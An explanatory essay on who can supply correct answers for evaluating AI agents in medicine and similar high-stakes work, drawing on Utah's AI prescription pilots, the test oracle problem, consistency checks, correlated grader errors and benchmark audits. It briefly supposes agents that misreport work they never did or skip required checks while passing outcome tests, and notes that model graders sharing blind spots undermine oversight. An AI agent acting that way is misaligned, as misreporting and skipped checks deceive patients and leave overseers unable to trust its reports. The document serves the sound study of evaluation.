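# Who supplies the correct answers for evaluating AI agents in high-stakes work

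## What a correct answer is for an AI agent, and who could know it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to finish a task. Most current agents consist of a large language model and a program that lets the model search databases, fill in forms, run code or send orders, with each step depending on the result of the last. To evaluate an agent, a tester gives it tasks and counts how many it completes correctly. A person or procedure has to decide what "correctly" means for each task, and few people can do this in medicine, law, finance and critical software.

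In an invented case, a group of clinics uses an agent to handle prescription renewals. A 67-year-old woman asks for another 90 days of metformin, a common diabetes drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. The agent confirms her identity, asks about side effects (she reports none), and sees in her pharmacy records that she has collected the drug on time for four years. It sends the renewal to her pharmacy and tells her it has renewed the prescription. Three weeks earlier, a hospital in another town tested her blood and found her kidney function so low that most doctors would stop the drug. Neither the clinics nor the agent has that result.

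A pharmacist could confirm that the drug, dose and quantity match the old prescription. A doctor with only the pharmacy records would probably approve the renewal, but one with the hospital's file would not. The patient may feel well for months whether or not the prescription is renewed.

The case is close to current practice. In January 2026, Utah let a company called Doctronic start using an AI agent to renew prescriptions under a temporary waiver of state rules. According to ABC News in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, checks a national pharmacy database, and then either renews the drug or passes the patient to a doctor. In October, a second company, Nolla Health, announced state authorisation for an AI that issues initial prescriptions for acne, as ABC News reported in *Utah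 medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy grants these waivers. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what such an agent may miss when it has a pharmacy's record of filled prescriptions but not the full health record, including laboratory values, new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy, and a note that a specialist has stopped the drug. The Office still advised against requiring access to the full record. It argued that pharmacists and covering doctors often renew drugs with limited information, so a strict rule would hold the AI to a standard that several ordinary channels do not meet. It also conceded that the missing information matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot deals with.

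That argument involves two meanings of "correct". A renewal can be correct because a careful clinician with the same record would have made it, or because it was good for the patient. The metformin renewal met the first standard but not the second, so someone has to choose between them before anyone can score the agent.

### Ground truth, reference answers and the test oracle problem

Ground truth is whether an output or action was in fact correct, even if no one knows. A reference answer is the recorded answer, label or required end state that a tester scores the agent against, and it may be wrong. The full set of reference answers for a test is its answer key. An oracle is any procedure that decides whether an output is correct. Suppose the standard is the patient's good, and a test builder asks a doctor to label the metformin request using only the pharmacy records. The reference answer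 is "renew", but the ground truth is that the agent should not have renewed the metformin. An oracle that compares the agent's action with the label will score the mistaken renewal as correct.

Software engineers ran into this difficulty decades before language models. To test a program, they need an input and a way to tell whether the output is right, which they have called a test oracle since William Howden's work in 1978. *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), by the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, calls a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Such programs include those that people write because they don't know the answer and those that produce more output than anyone can check. Weyuker also discusses testers who are sure of the right output but mistaken. A renewal agent fits her definition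 of non-testable because the clinics would have little use for it if they had a doctor free to work out the right answer to every request.

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, surveyed the research that followed and gave the terms exact definitions. They treat an oracle as a function D. It takes a record *a* of a test, meaning what the tester did to the system and what the tester then observed, and returns true or false. The function is partial, so for some records it returns nothing, as when a doctor replies that she cannot judge without a blood test. Ground truth, G, is an ideal oracle that gives the right verdict on every record. Outside trivial cases nobody can know it, but it supplies a yardstick for real oracles. An oracle is sound if

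D(a) ⇒ G(a),

so that everything it accepts is in fact right. It is complete if

G(a) ⇒ D(a),

so that it accepts everything that is right. A check that passes any renewal of a drug the patient has collected on time is not sound, since it passes the metformin. A check that insists on a 90-day supply is not complete, since it fails an agent that sends 30 days' worth and asks for a blood test. Real oracles cannot in general have both properties. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey from 2026, draws the practical consequence: because a faulty oracle can reject valid behaviour or overlook a defect, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts checking the oracle as part of the testing problem.

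Barr and colleagues also sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle they studied. In 317, the oracle came from a formal specification. In 245, the researchers derived it from another source, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program, and 76 relied on obvious faults such as crashes. Only 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge.

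Part of a prescription-renewal agent's work has a specification. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state forbids Doctronic's agent to handle controlled substances, change a treatment plan or start a new prescription. A program could check compliance with most of these rules. But whether a particular patient should stay on a particular drug is the kind of question those 56 publications addressed.

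### What the agent reports and what it leaves behind

An agent's own account of its work is poor evidence that it did the work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Claude developer Anthropic, therefore separates the transcript from the outcome. The transcript is the complete record of an attempt, including the agent's messages, tool calls and their results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent finishes with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

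Programs can score outcomes of this kind. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, that is scored this way. Each task comes with a reference sequence of actions. The test software carries out those actions itself, and the oracle compares the resulting database with the one the agent left. The oracle also searches the agent's replies for required strings.

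A check like that would catch a renewal agent that reported a renewal it never sent. It would miss the metformin error, because the order reached the pharmacy as the agent reported. The outcome in Anthropic's sense also differs from the later outcome, which is what happens to the patient over the following months.

When an agent's report doesn't match the outcome, the tester still does not know why. The agent may have misled the patient, or the pharmacy's system may have confirmed an order that failed. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate oracle problem, because testers need evidence of what the agent judged to be true when it reported. Without good evidence, they can mistake a factual error for dishonesty.

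An agent can also reach the correct end state without doing the work properly. Utah requires its renewal agent to verify the medication, screen for new side effects, check interactions and allergies, and ask whether the drug still works. An agent that skipped all these steps and renewed a harmless prescription would still leave the database in the correct state. For claims about how an agent works, the oracle therefore has to check the agent's steps as well as the result. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) sets out the same requirement for military systems.

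### Why agents are harder to score than question-answering systems

A tester can grade a question-answering system by comparing its answers with an answer key, but an agent's task often has no single correct answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls correctness for agents "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can lead to different, equally acceptable responses. For many prescription renewals, an agent could reasonably send a 90-day supply, send a 30-day supply and ask for a test, or refer the patient to a doctor. If the reference answer lists only one of these, the tester will mark the others as failures.

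Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking task, and the test marked the attempt as failed. Anthropic considers the solution better for the user than the one the test expected, though an airline might well have agreed that the attempt failed.

Agents also make changes nobody asked for. An agent renewing metformin might cancel another drug that it mistakes for a duplicate, and an oracle that checks only the metformin order won't detect the cancellation. Long tasks are harder to evaluate because an early mistake affects later steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, with independent errors and no recovery, it completes the task without error about 67% of the time. When it fails, someone has to find the bad step in a long transcript. Later outcomes may take months to observe, and by then the developer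 may have replaced the model.

When a task has no single correct answer, testers often grade the output with a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted. A rubric for prescription renewals might give three points for asking about side effects and five for noticing that there is no recent kidney test, and subtract ten for renewing a drug that a specialist has stopped. Those weights reflect somebody's medical judgement. A doctor can apply the rubric by hand, but doctors are expensive and transcripts are long, so testers often use a model grader, a language model that judges another system's output. Anthropic notes that model graders need to be calibrated against human graders.

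Asking a model grader the same question many times does not remove that need. The definitions in Barr and colleagues allow for an oracle whose verdicts vary by chance, but require that on any given case it favour the right verdict with a probability clearly above one half. A tester can then get as close to certainty as she likes by sampling repeatedly. But if the grader favours the wrong verdict on a case, perhaps because it lacks the information that metformin is dangerous with failing kidneys, repeated sampling makes her just as certain of the wrong verdict. The same problem applies to any consistency check, a test of whether outputs agree with each other or obey a logical rule, made without a reference answer.

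Anthropic advises test builders to write tasks on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to rework any that don't meet this standard. This makes scores less noisy, but it may also leave tests with fewer requests on which experts disagree, even though a clinic's patients will still make such requests.

### What makes work high-stakes

A domain is high-stakes when errors are serious, hard to reverse and often unnoticed. A badly drafted contract clause may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan never learns that the applicant would have repaid it, and a flaw in critical software can stay hidden until an attacker finds it. Much agent work needs less care. A traveller whose agent books the wrong flight sees the mistake on the ticket and can often change the booking.

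US federal policy decides which uses of AI carry extra duties by what the decision affects. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, recount that a 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office imposed such duties on AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions about safety or about key personal interests, such as benefits or immigration status. A 2025 memorandum replaced those categories with a single class of "high-impact AI". Unseen errors are the worst problem for evaluation, because an operator could simply count mistakes that came to light on their own.

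An agent can't avoid errors by refusing every doubtful request, because refusals can be wrong too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their prescribed medicines. A patient who gives up after the agent wrongly turns them away may never appear in a safety report.

### The parties and what each can see

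Five kinds of party might supply the correct answer or check it. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or agent. It sees how the system works and how it did in its own tests, and it wants a product that improves and sells. The operator is the organisation that puts the agent to work and is responsible for its use, such as a hospital or bank. It sees its own records and wants the work done cheaply without harm or lawsuits. A domain expert is a person qualified to do or judge the work, such as a physician or lawyer. She sees whatever part of the case she is given and wants to reach a verdict her colleagues would respect. An evaluation vendor is a company that sells evaluation software, test sets, expert labels or test results. It sees what its customers send and wants their repeat business. An independent evaluator is an organisation that tests a system it neither builds nor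 sells and reports to others. It sees what its access terms allow and wants findings that outsiders will trust, but it needs someone to pay for the work. Some independent evaluators are also evaluation vendors.

In the metformin case none of the five has the hospital's blood test unless somebody thinks to ask for it.

The roles overlap in practice. Doctronic builds its agent and also runs the telehealth service whose doctors take over the difficult cases. Its terms of service included a clause that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed to strike out. Customers can also be prevented from evaluating a product. Ho and colleagues describe a law school whose licence for an AI product would have barred it from any "test or review" of the system, until late negotiations removed the restriction. A regulator may also depend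 on the company it regulates for evidence. The Utah office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page describes monthly reports from Doctronic, along with the company's own analyses of cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed. The company therefore prepares much of the evidence used in adjudication, which means settling a disputed label by weighing the evidence for each side.

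The Utah pilots rely mainly on physicians to supply the correct answers. In the first phase of Doctronic's pilot, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the review happens soon afterwards, and in the third, physicians review only a random sample. Nolla Health's pilot moves from one stage to the next if, among other conditions, the AI agrees with physicians 95% of the time and no serious adverse event occurs. In a joint letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board, the American College of Physicians (ACP) objected that agreement between the Doctronic tool and its reviewers does not, on its own, establish safety. It added that doctors sometimes discover that a patient is getting worse when they handle a refill request. The objection is strong when the reviewer works from the same record as the agent, because both would then approve the metformin.

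Utah has not settled who is entitled to judge the AI's decisions. A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the renewal program, according to ABC News. Eleven of the 14 members of the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the program. The Utah Department of Commerce declined, saying a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and invited the licensing board to look at how often the AI and the physicians agreed.

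## What consistency checks can and cannot show

Utah's pilots compare an AI's decisions with those of physicians. Comparing an agent's outputs with each other, or with those of other models, is cheaper because it requires neither a physician nor a reference answer. The simplest consistency check is to submit the same request many times and see whether the agent's decision changes. A tester can also reword the request, or ask two questions whose answers must be consistent, such as whether metformin is safe for this patient and whether it is unsafe. Testers can also give the case to several models and count how many agree.

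Software engineers call a more general version metamorphic testing. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998 as a way around the oracle problem, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). The tester changes an input in a planned way and checks whether the output changes or stays the same as expected. The rule linking the input change to the expected output is called a metamorphic relation. In an example from *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a program classifies a sentence as positive or negative. For a renewal agent, a tester might use the rule that if the agent has refused to renew a patient's metformin, adding a blood test that shows failing kidneys must not make it approve the renewal.

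### Rules that connect several answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put all such rules into one form. Let f be a model, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be inputs whose correct answers nobody knows. The tester finds a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers such that whenever P holds for the inputs, Q must hold for the true answers. The model is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

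P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

In one experiment, Fluri and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each should get bail. For every suspect, they also wrote ten altered records that were clearly better or worse than the original, by switching the charge between a misdemeanour and a felony or by changing the number of earlier crimes. The rule was that the model should not refuse bail on one record and grant it on another that was worse but otherwise identical. They could check this without deciding who deserved bail. The model broke the rule for 78 suspects, or 5%.

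If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, because the true answers satisfy Q. The violation does not show which one, so the model may have been wrong to refuse bail on the first record or wrong to grant it on the second.

Passing a consistency check does not show that a model's answers are correct. A model that refuses bail to everyone never breaks the bail rule, no matter how many suspects the tester tries. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes three of the four forecasting checks that Fluri and colleagues devised. Its forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to one, rewording a question doesn't change its forecast, and its conditional forecasts satisfy Bayes' rule because both sides equal 0.5 × 0.5. The agent in the metformin case could also pass by giving the same answer to every wording and refusing whenever the tester adds a bad kidney result,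 but it would still renew the drug for the woman whose result it never received. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, a check based on a valid rule is complete, because it never rejects a set of correct answers, but it is not sound, because it can accept incorrect ones.

The rule has to be valid. Fluri and colleagues used language models to write some of their paraphrases, checked them by hand, and acknowledged that a few may have changed the meaning. Agents are also harder to check because different actions may both be acceptable, such as a 90-day supply after one wording and a 30-day supply with a blood test after another. The tester then has to write Q loosely enough to allow both, so it catches fewer errors.

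Developers can also improve a model's score on one check without making the model more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer the two together, serious violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. The samples were small, and the researchers treat the result as only slight evidence.

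A model can give the same answer on most runs and still often be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. On one of the tests, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the trials, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those trials. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated itself less and was slightly more accurate. Agreement was still positively correlated with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, with correlations ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

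### Three graders who are each right 90% of the time

Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three model graders judge whether an agent's renewals were right, and each is correct on 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. Now suppose they make mistakes only when the decisive blood test is in another hospital's files, which happens in 10% of cases. In all of those cases, all three approve a renewal they should have rejected.

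| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent errors | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | 900 |
| Graders disagree | 270 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 100 |
| Majority wrong | 28 | 100 |

A tester without reference answers can measure only how often the graders disagree. By that measure the second panel looks much better, because its graders never disagree. If a doctor with the full file reviews every case on which the graders split, one error remains undetected with the first panel, compared with 100 with the second.

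Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the rate at which two graders err together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two graders are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that both are wrong on the same item is 1% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0, 4.6% when ρ is 0.4, and 10% when ρ is 1. A tester needs reference answers to measure ρ.

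### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Statisticians have nevertheless found ways to estimate accuracy without reference answers. They call them latent-class methods, because the true class of each case is latent, or hidden. A simplified version shows how they work. Assume that grader i is right with probability aᵢ whatever the true answer is, and that the graders' errors are independent. Two graders give the same yes-or-no verdict when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree at the rate

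Aᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ).

Let cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a grader who is always wrong. The equation then simplifies to 2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = cᵢcⱼ. Three graders form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns, and so

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

In the independent panel, each pair agrees on 82% of cases, so each bracket equals 0.64. Therefore c₁² is also 0.64, and c₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. This means the first grader is right either 90% or 10% of the time.

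More data on how often graders agree cannot establish whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong, because swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout would leave every pair's agreement rate unchanged. The tester has to assume that the graders do better than chance, which is a claim about correctness from outside the data. The assumption that graders make their errors independently matters even more. In the panel with the blind spot, all the graders get the same 10% of cases wrong, so every pair agrees on 100% of cases and the calculation gives an accuracy of 100% instead of the true 90%.

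The full methods let a grader's accuracy depend on the true answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates the error rates of people who compile patient records when the true entries are unknown. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes the procedure, which can start by treating the majority opinion as provisionally true and computing each observer's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to revise the probability of each possible answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

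Estimating observers' error rates from a single group of patients requires three observers. Each observer has a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate, and the share of patients with the disease is also unknown, which makes seven unknowns. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, and since the total number of patients is fixed, counting the patterns gives seven independent numbers. In one example, three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. The method estimated that the radiologists had missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the true cases. Because all seven numbers were needed to estimate the seven unknowns, none remained to test whether the radiologists' errors were independent.

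Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, needed only two tests, which they applied to two populations with different rates of the disease. They assumed that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the two tests err independently. They used data from two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. They could check the estimated miss rates only because the sanatorium researchers had also tested 362 patients whose tuberculosis was proved by laboratory culture. The tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of those patients, close to the estimates.

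Hui and Walter's data fit a mirror-image solution equally well, in which 97.3% of the school group has tuberculosis and both tests are nearly always wrong. They excluded it by requiring the established test to be better than chance. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistics program Stan, does the same with starting assumptions that favour better-than-chance raters. It is reasonable to assume that graders are better than chance on average, but they do worse than chance on the cases where all of them lack the same blood test.

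When graders tend to make the same errors, the methods overestimate their accuracy. Walter and Irwig expected this among clinicians with similar training, who tend to misclassify the same patients. They added that a good observer may look bad because the others share errors. For example, if a physician and two models grade the same renewals, and both models miss the same problems, the method can underestimate the physician's accuracy because the physician noticed them.

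The methods are still useful where the usual alternative is worse. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) drops the assumption of independence for language models because they share training data and methods. The paper proves that, without this assumption, verdicts alone are consistent with any share of correct outputs from 0% to 100%, because the verdicts might carry no information. Assuming that correct outputs receive at least as many approvals as wrong ones does not help, because the numbers could be equal.

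Measurements from outside the panel do narrow the possible range for the share of an agent's outputs that are correct. Suppose a panel accepts 90% of the outputs, and experts have established from a sample that it accepts at least 95% of correct outputs and rejects at least 80% of wrong ones. Under the bounds of Chen and colleagues, the share of correct outputs is then between (0.9 + 0.8 − 1)/0.8, or 87.5%, and 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%.

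### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with reference answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

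Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they are also less likely to catch each other's remaining ones.

Model graders have this problem too, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that model graders therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves. In one case from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

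For larger panels, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. Weighting the better models more heavily, or applying Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters. "Wrong" means different from the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the labels for some of the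 51 may be disputable. But the panel was also equivalent to only two independent votes on a different task, in which the models chose the better of two responses.

Models also make the same mistakes in fields closer to high-stakes work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

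Choosing models from different families does little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights, using classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it did not fall. Much of the overlap would be expected from the models' individual error rates alone. These measurements all use short questions, and the overlap could be larger or smaller on long agent tasks.

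### Why testers use the checks anyway

Consistency checks find real faults and require little human labor per test. A tester can write a metamorphic relation once and apply it to any number of inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, used only 36 relations to run about 560,000 tests on three language models. Paying physicians to label that many cases would be prohibitively expensive. Meta, NASA and Google have used metamorphic testing, according to *From Untestable to Testable*.

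The checks also work on systems that outperform every available expert. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. In some positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69 percentage points, though the true chances did not change. A novice can see that at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong.

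Contradictions can prove that two models share an error. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. In their illustration, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the check detects the shared error. In the other four, they reject the true claim, and the check cannot distinguish this from agreement on the truth. On three of their real datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, but contradictions alone proved only 2% to 11% false. Training a model to answer such pairs consistently would leave even fewer errors that the check could detect.

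Experts have little time, and consistency checks help them decide where to spend it. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that lists the pairs of inputs on which a model broke a rule, so that a person can look for the fault. Disagreement between models also points to errors. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement between two models exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

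To find the other errors, experts also have to review cases on which the models agree. The panel with the blind spot has no disputed cases, so a doctor who reviewed only those would find no errors. If she instead checked 50 randomly chosen unanimous cases against the hospital's file, she could expect to find about five errors, with about a 0.5% chance of finding none.

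## Answers from programs, records and planted faults

A tester can check parts of an agent's work without having an expert look at every case, as a doctor must when she checks renewals against a hospital's file. A program can read the database the agent changed, run the code it wrote, check a proof, or compare a figure with an official record. A tester can also plant a fault and see whether the agent finds it. In each case a person decides in advance what counts as correct, and a program applies that decision as often as needed.

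### Checks of the final state

Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop software through the screen, as a person would. Test builders often score them by the state in which they leave a database, file or application. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method requires experts to write a checking program by hand for each task, and that these programs misjudge tasks with several valid solutions. Screenshots can't fully replace the programs, because the decisive evidence may be in a file, setting or background process that no screenshot shows.

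Cui and colleagues therefore built a second agent that can inspect the machine after the first has finished. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 55.9% of the tasks in the OSWorld-Verified benchmark, but succeeded 83.1% of the time as a verifier. The verifier still failed about one time in six, and a tester needs some other oracle to identify those failures.

Handwritten checkers make mistakes too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 recorded attempts that five public benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, separately labelled each recording as a real agent failure, good work that the checker had rejected, or a broken task. Two groups of people, who did not see the models' labels, then reviewed 104 of the recordings, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. For the other 46, the researchers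 accepted the label on which the models agreed, so those labels could still contain errors that both models made.

They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The checker had rejected an outcome that satisfied the task in 16 cases (10.7%), and the task was broken in the other seven (4.7%).

| Benchmark | What the checker inspects | Failures audited | Good work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
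|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a virtual machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in a company system | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | Answers found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

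The contrast between WorkArena and WebArena probably comes from what the agent has to produce. WorkArena's tasks take place in ServiceNow, a system companies use for administrative work, and the checker reads the fields the agent filled in, which usually have one acceptable value each. WebArena often compares the wording of an answer, and one of its checkers failed an agent that had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books. The samples are small, though. If one in ten of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no wrong ones about 8% of the time.

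AssistantBench has the same error rate as WebArena for a different reason. Its tasks depend on live websites, and agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHA pages, which are designed to block programs. One OSWorld task required agents to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The auditors' labels are uncertain. On the 104 recordings that everyone reviewed, one of the models labelled 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups labelled 20.2% wrong. The labels also depended on the evidence available. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model detected 8 checker errors instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

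The audit sampled only failures, so it did not measure how often the checkers passed bad work. Suppose an agent passes 40 tasks out of 100. If the checkers wrongly rejected 10.7% of the 60 failures, the agent completed about 46 tasks. But if six of the 40 passes were also undeserved, the original score was about right, even though about a dozen tasks were marked incorrectly. For a clinic or a bank, undeserved passes are more dangerous than wrongful rejections, and nobody has yet measured them on these benchmarks in the same way.

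### Software tests

A tester can check software written by an agent by running it. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from problems that developers have already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the developers' own tests determine whether an agent's patch is correct. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they check for damage to the rest of the program. The patch has to pass both kinds.

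A developer writes such tests to check one particular fix, and a different but correct fix may fail them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final judgement, found 200, or 27.4%.

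Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected working code. Others checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete code could pass. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the first kind of test is not complete and the second is not sound. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

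OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If both figures are right, the best model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. The tests may have been weak, or the model may have guessed the details they required or seen the original fix in training. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

Code can also pass good tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain a project. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, first studied this on a small scale in *Research Update* (2025), where agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR picked one attempt per task at random and judged whether the project could use the code without substantial extra work. It checked for missing functions, too few tests, missing documentation, formatting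 errors and other quality problems. The agents often wrote working code that was hard to use without changes.

METR's own staff did that reviewing. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR hired four active maintainers, the people who decide which proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) enter a project. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they would have accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

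METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests.

Part of the gap arises because maintainers rejected some patches for their style, which the tests were never meant to check. But other rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests should have failed them. The tests seem to reject valid solutions less often. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where this had happened.

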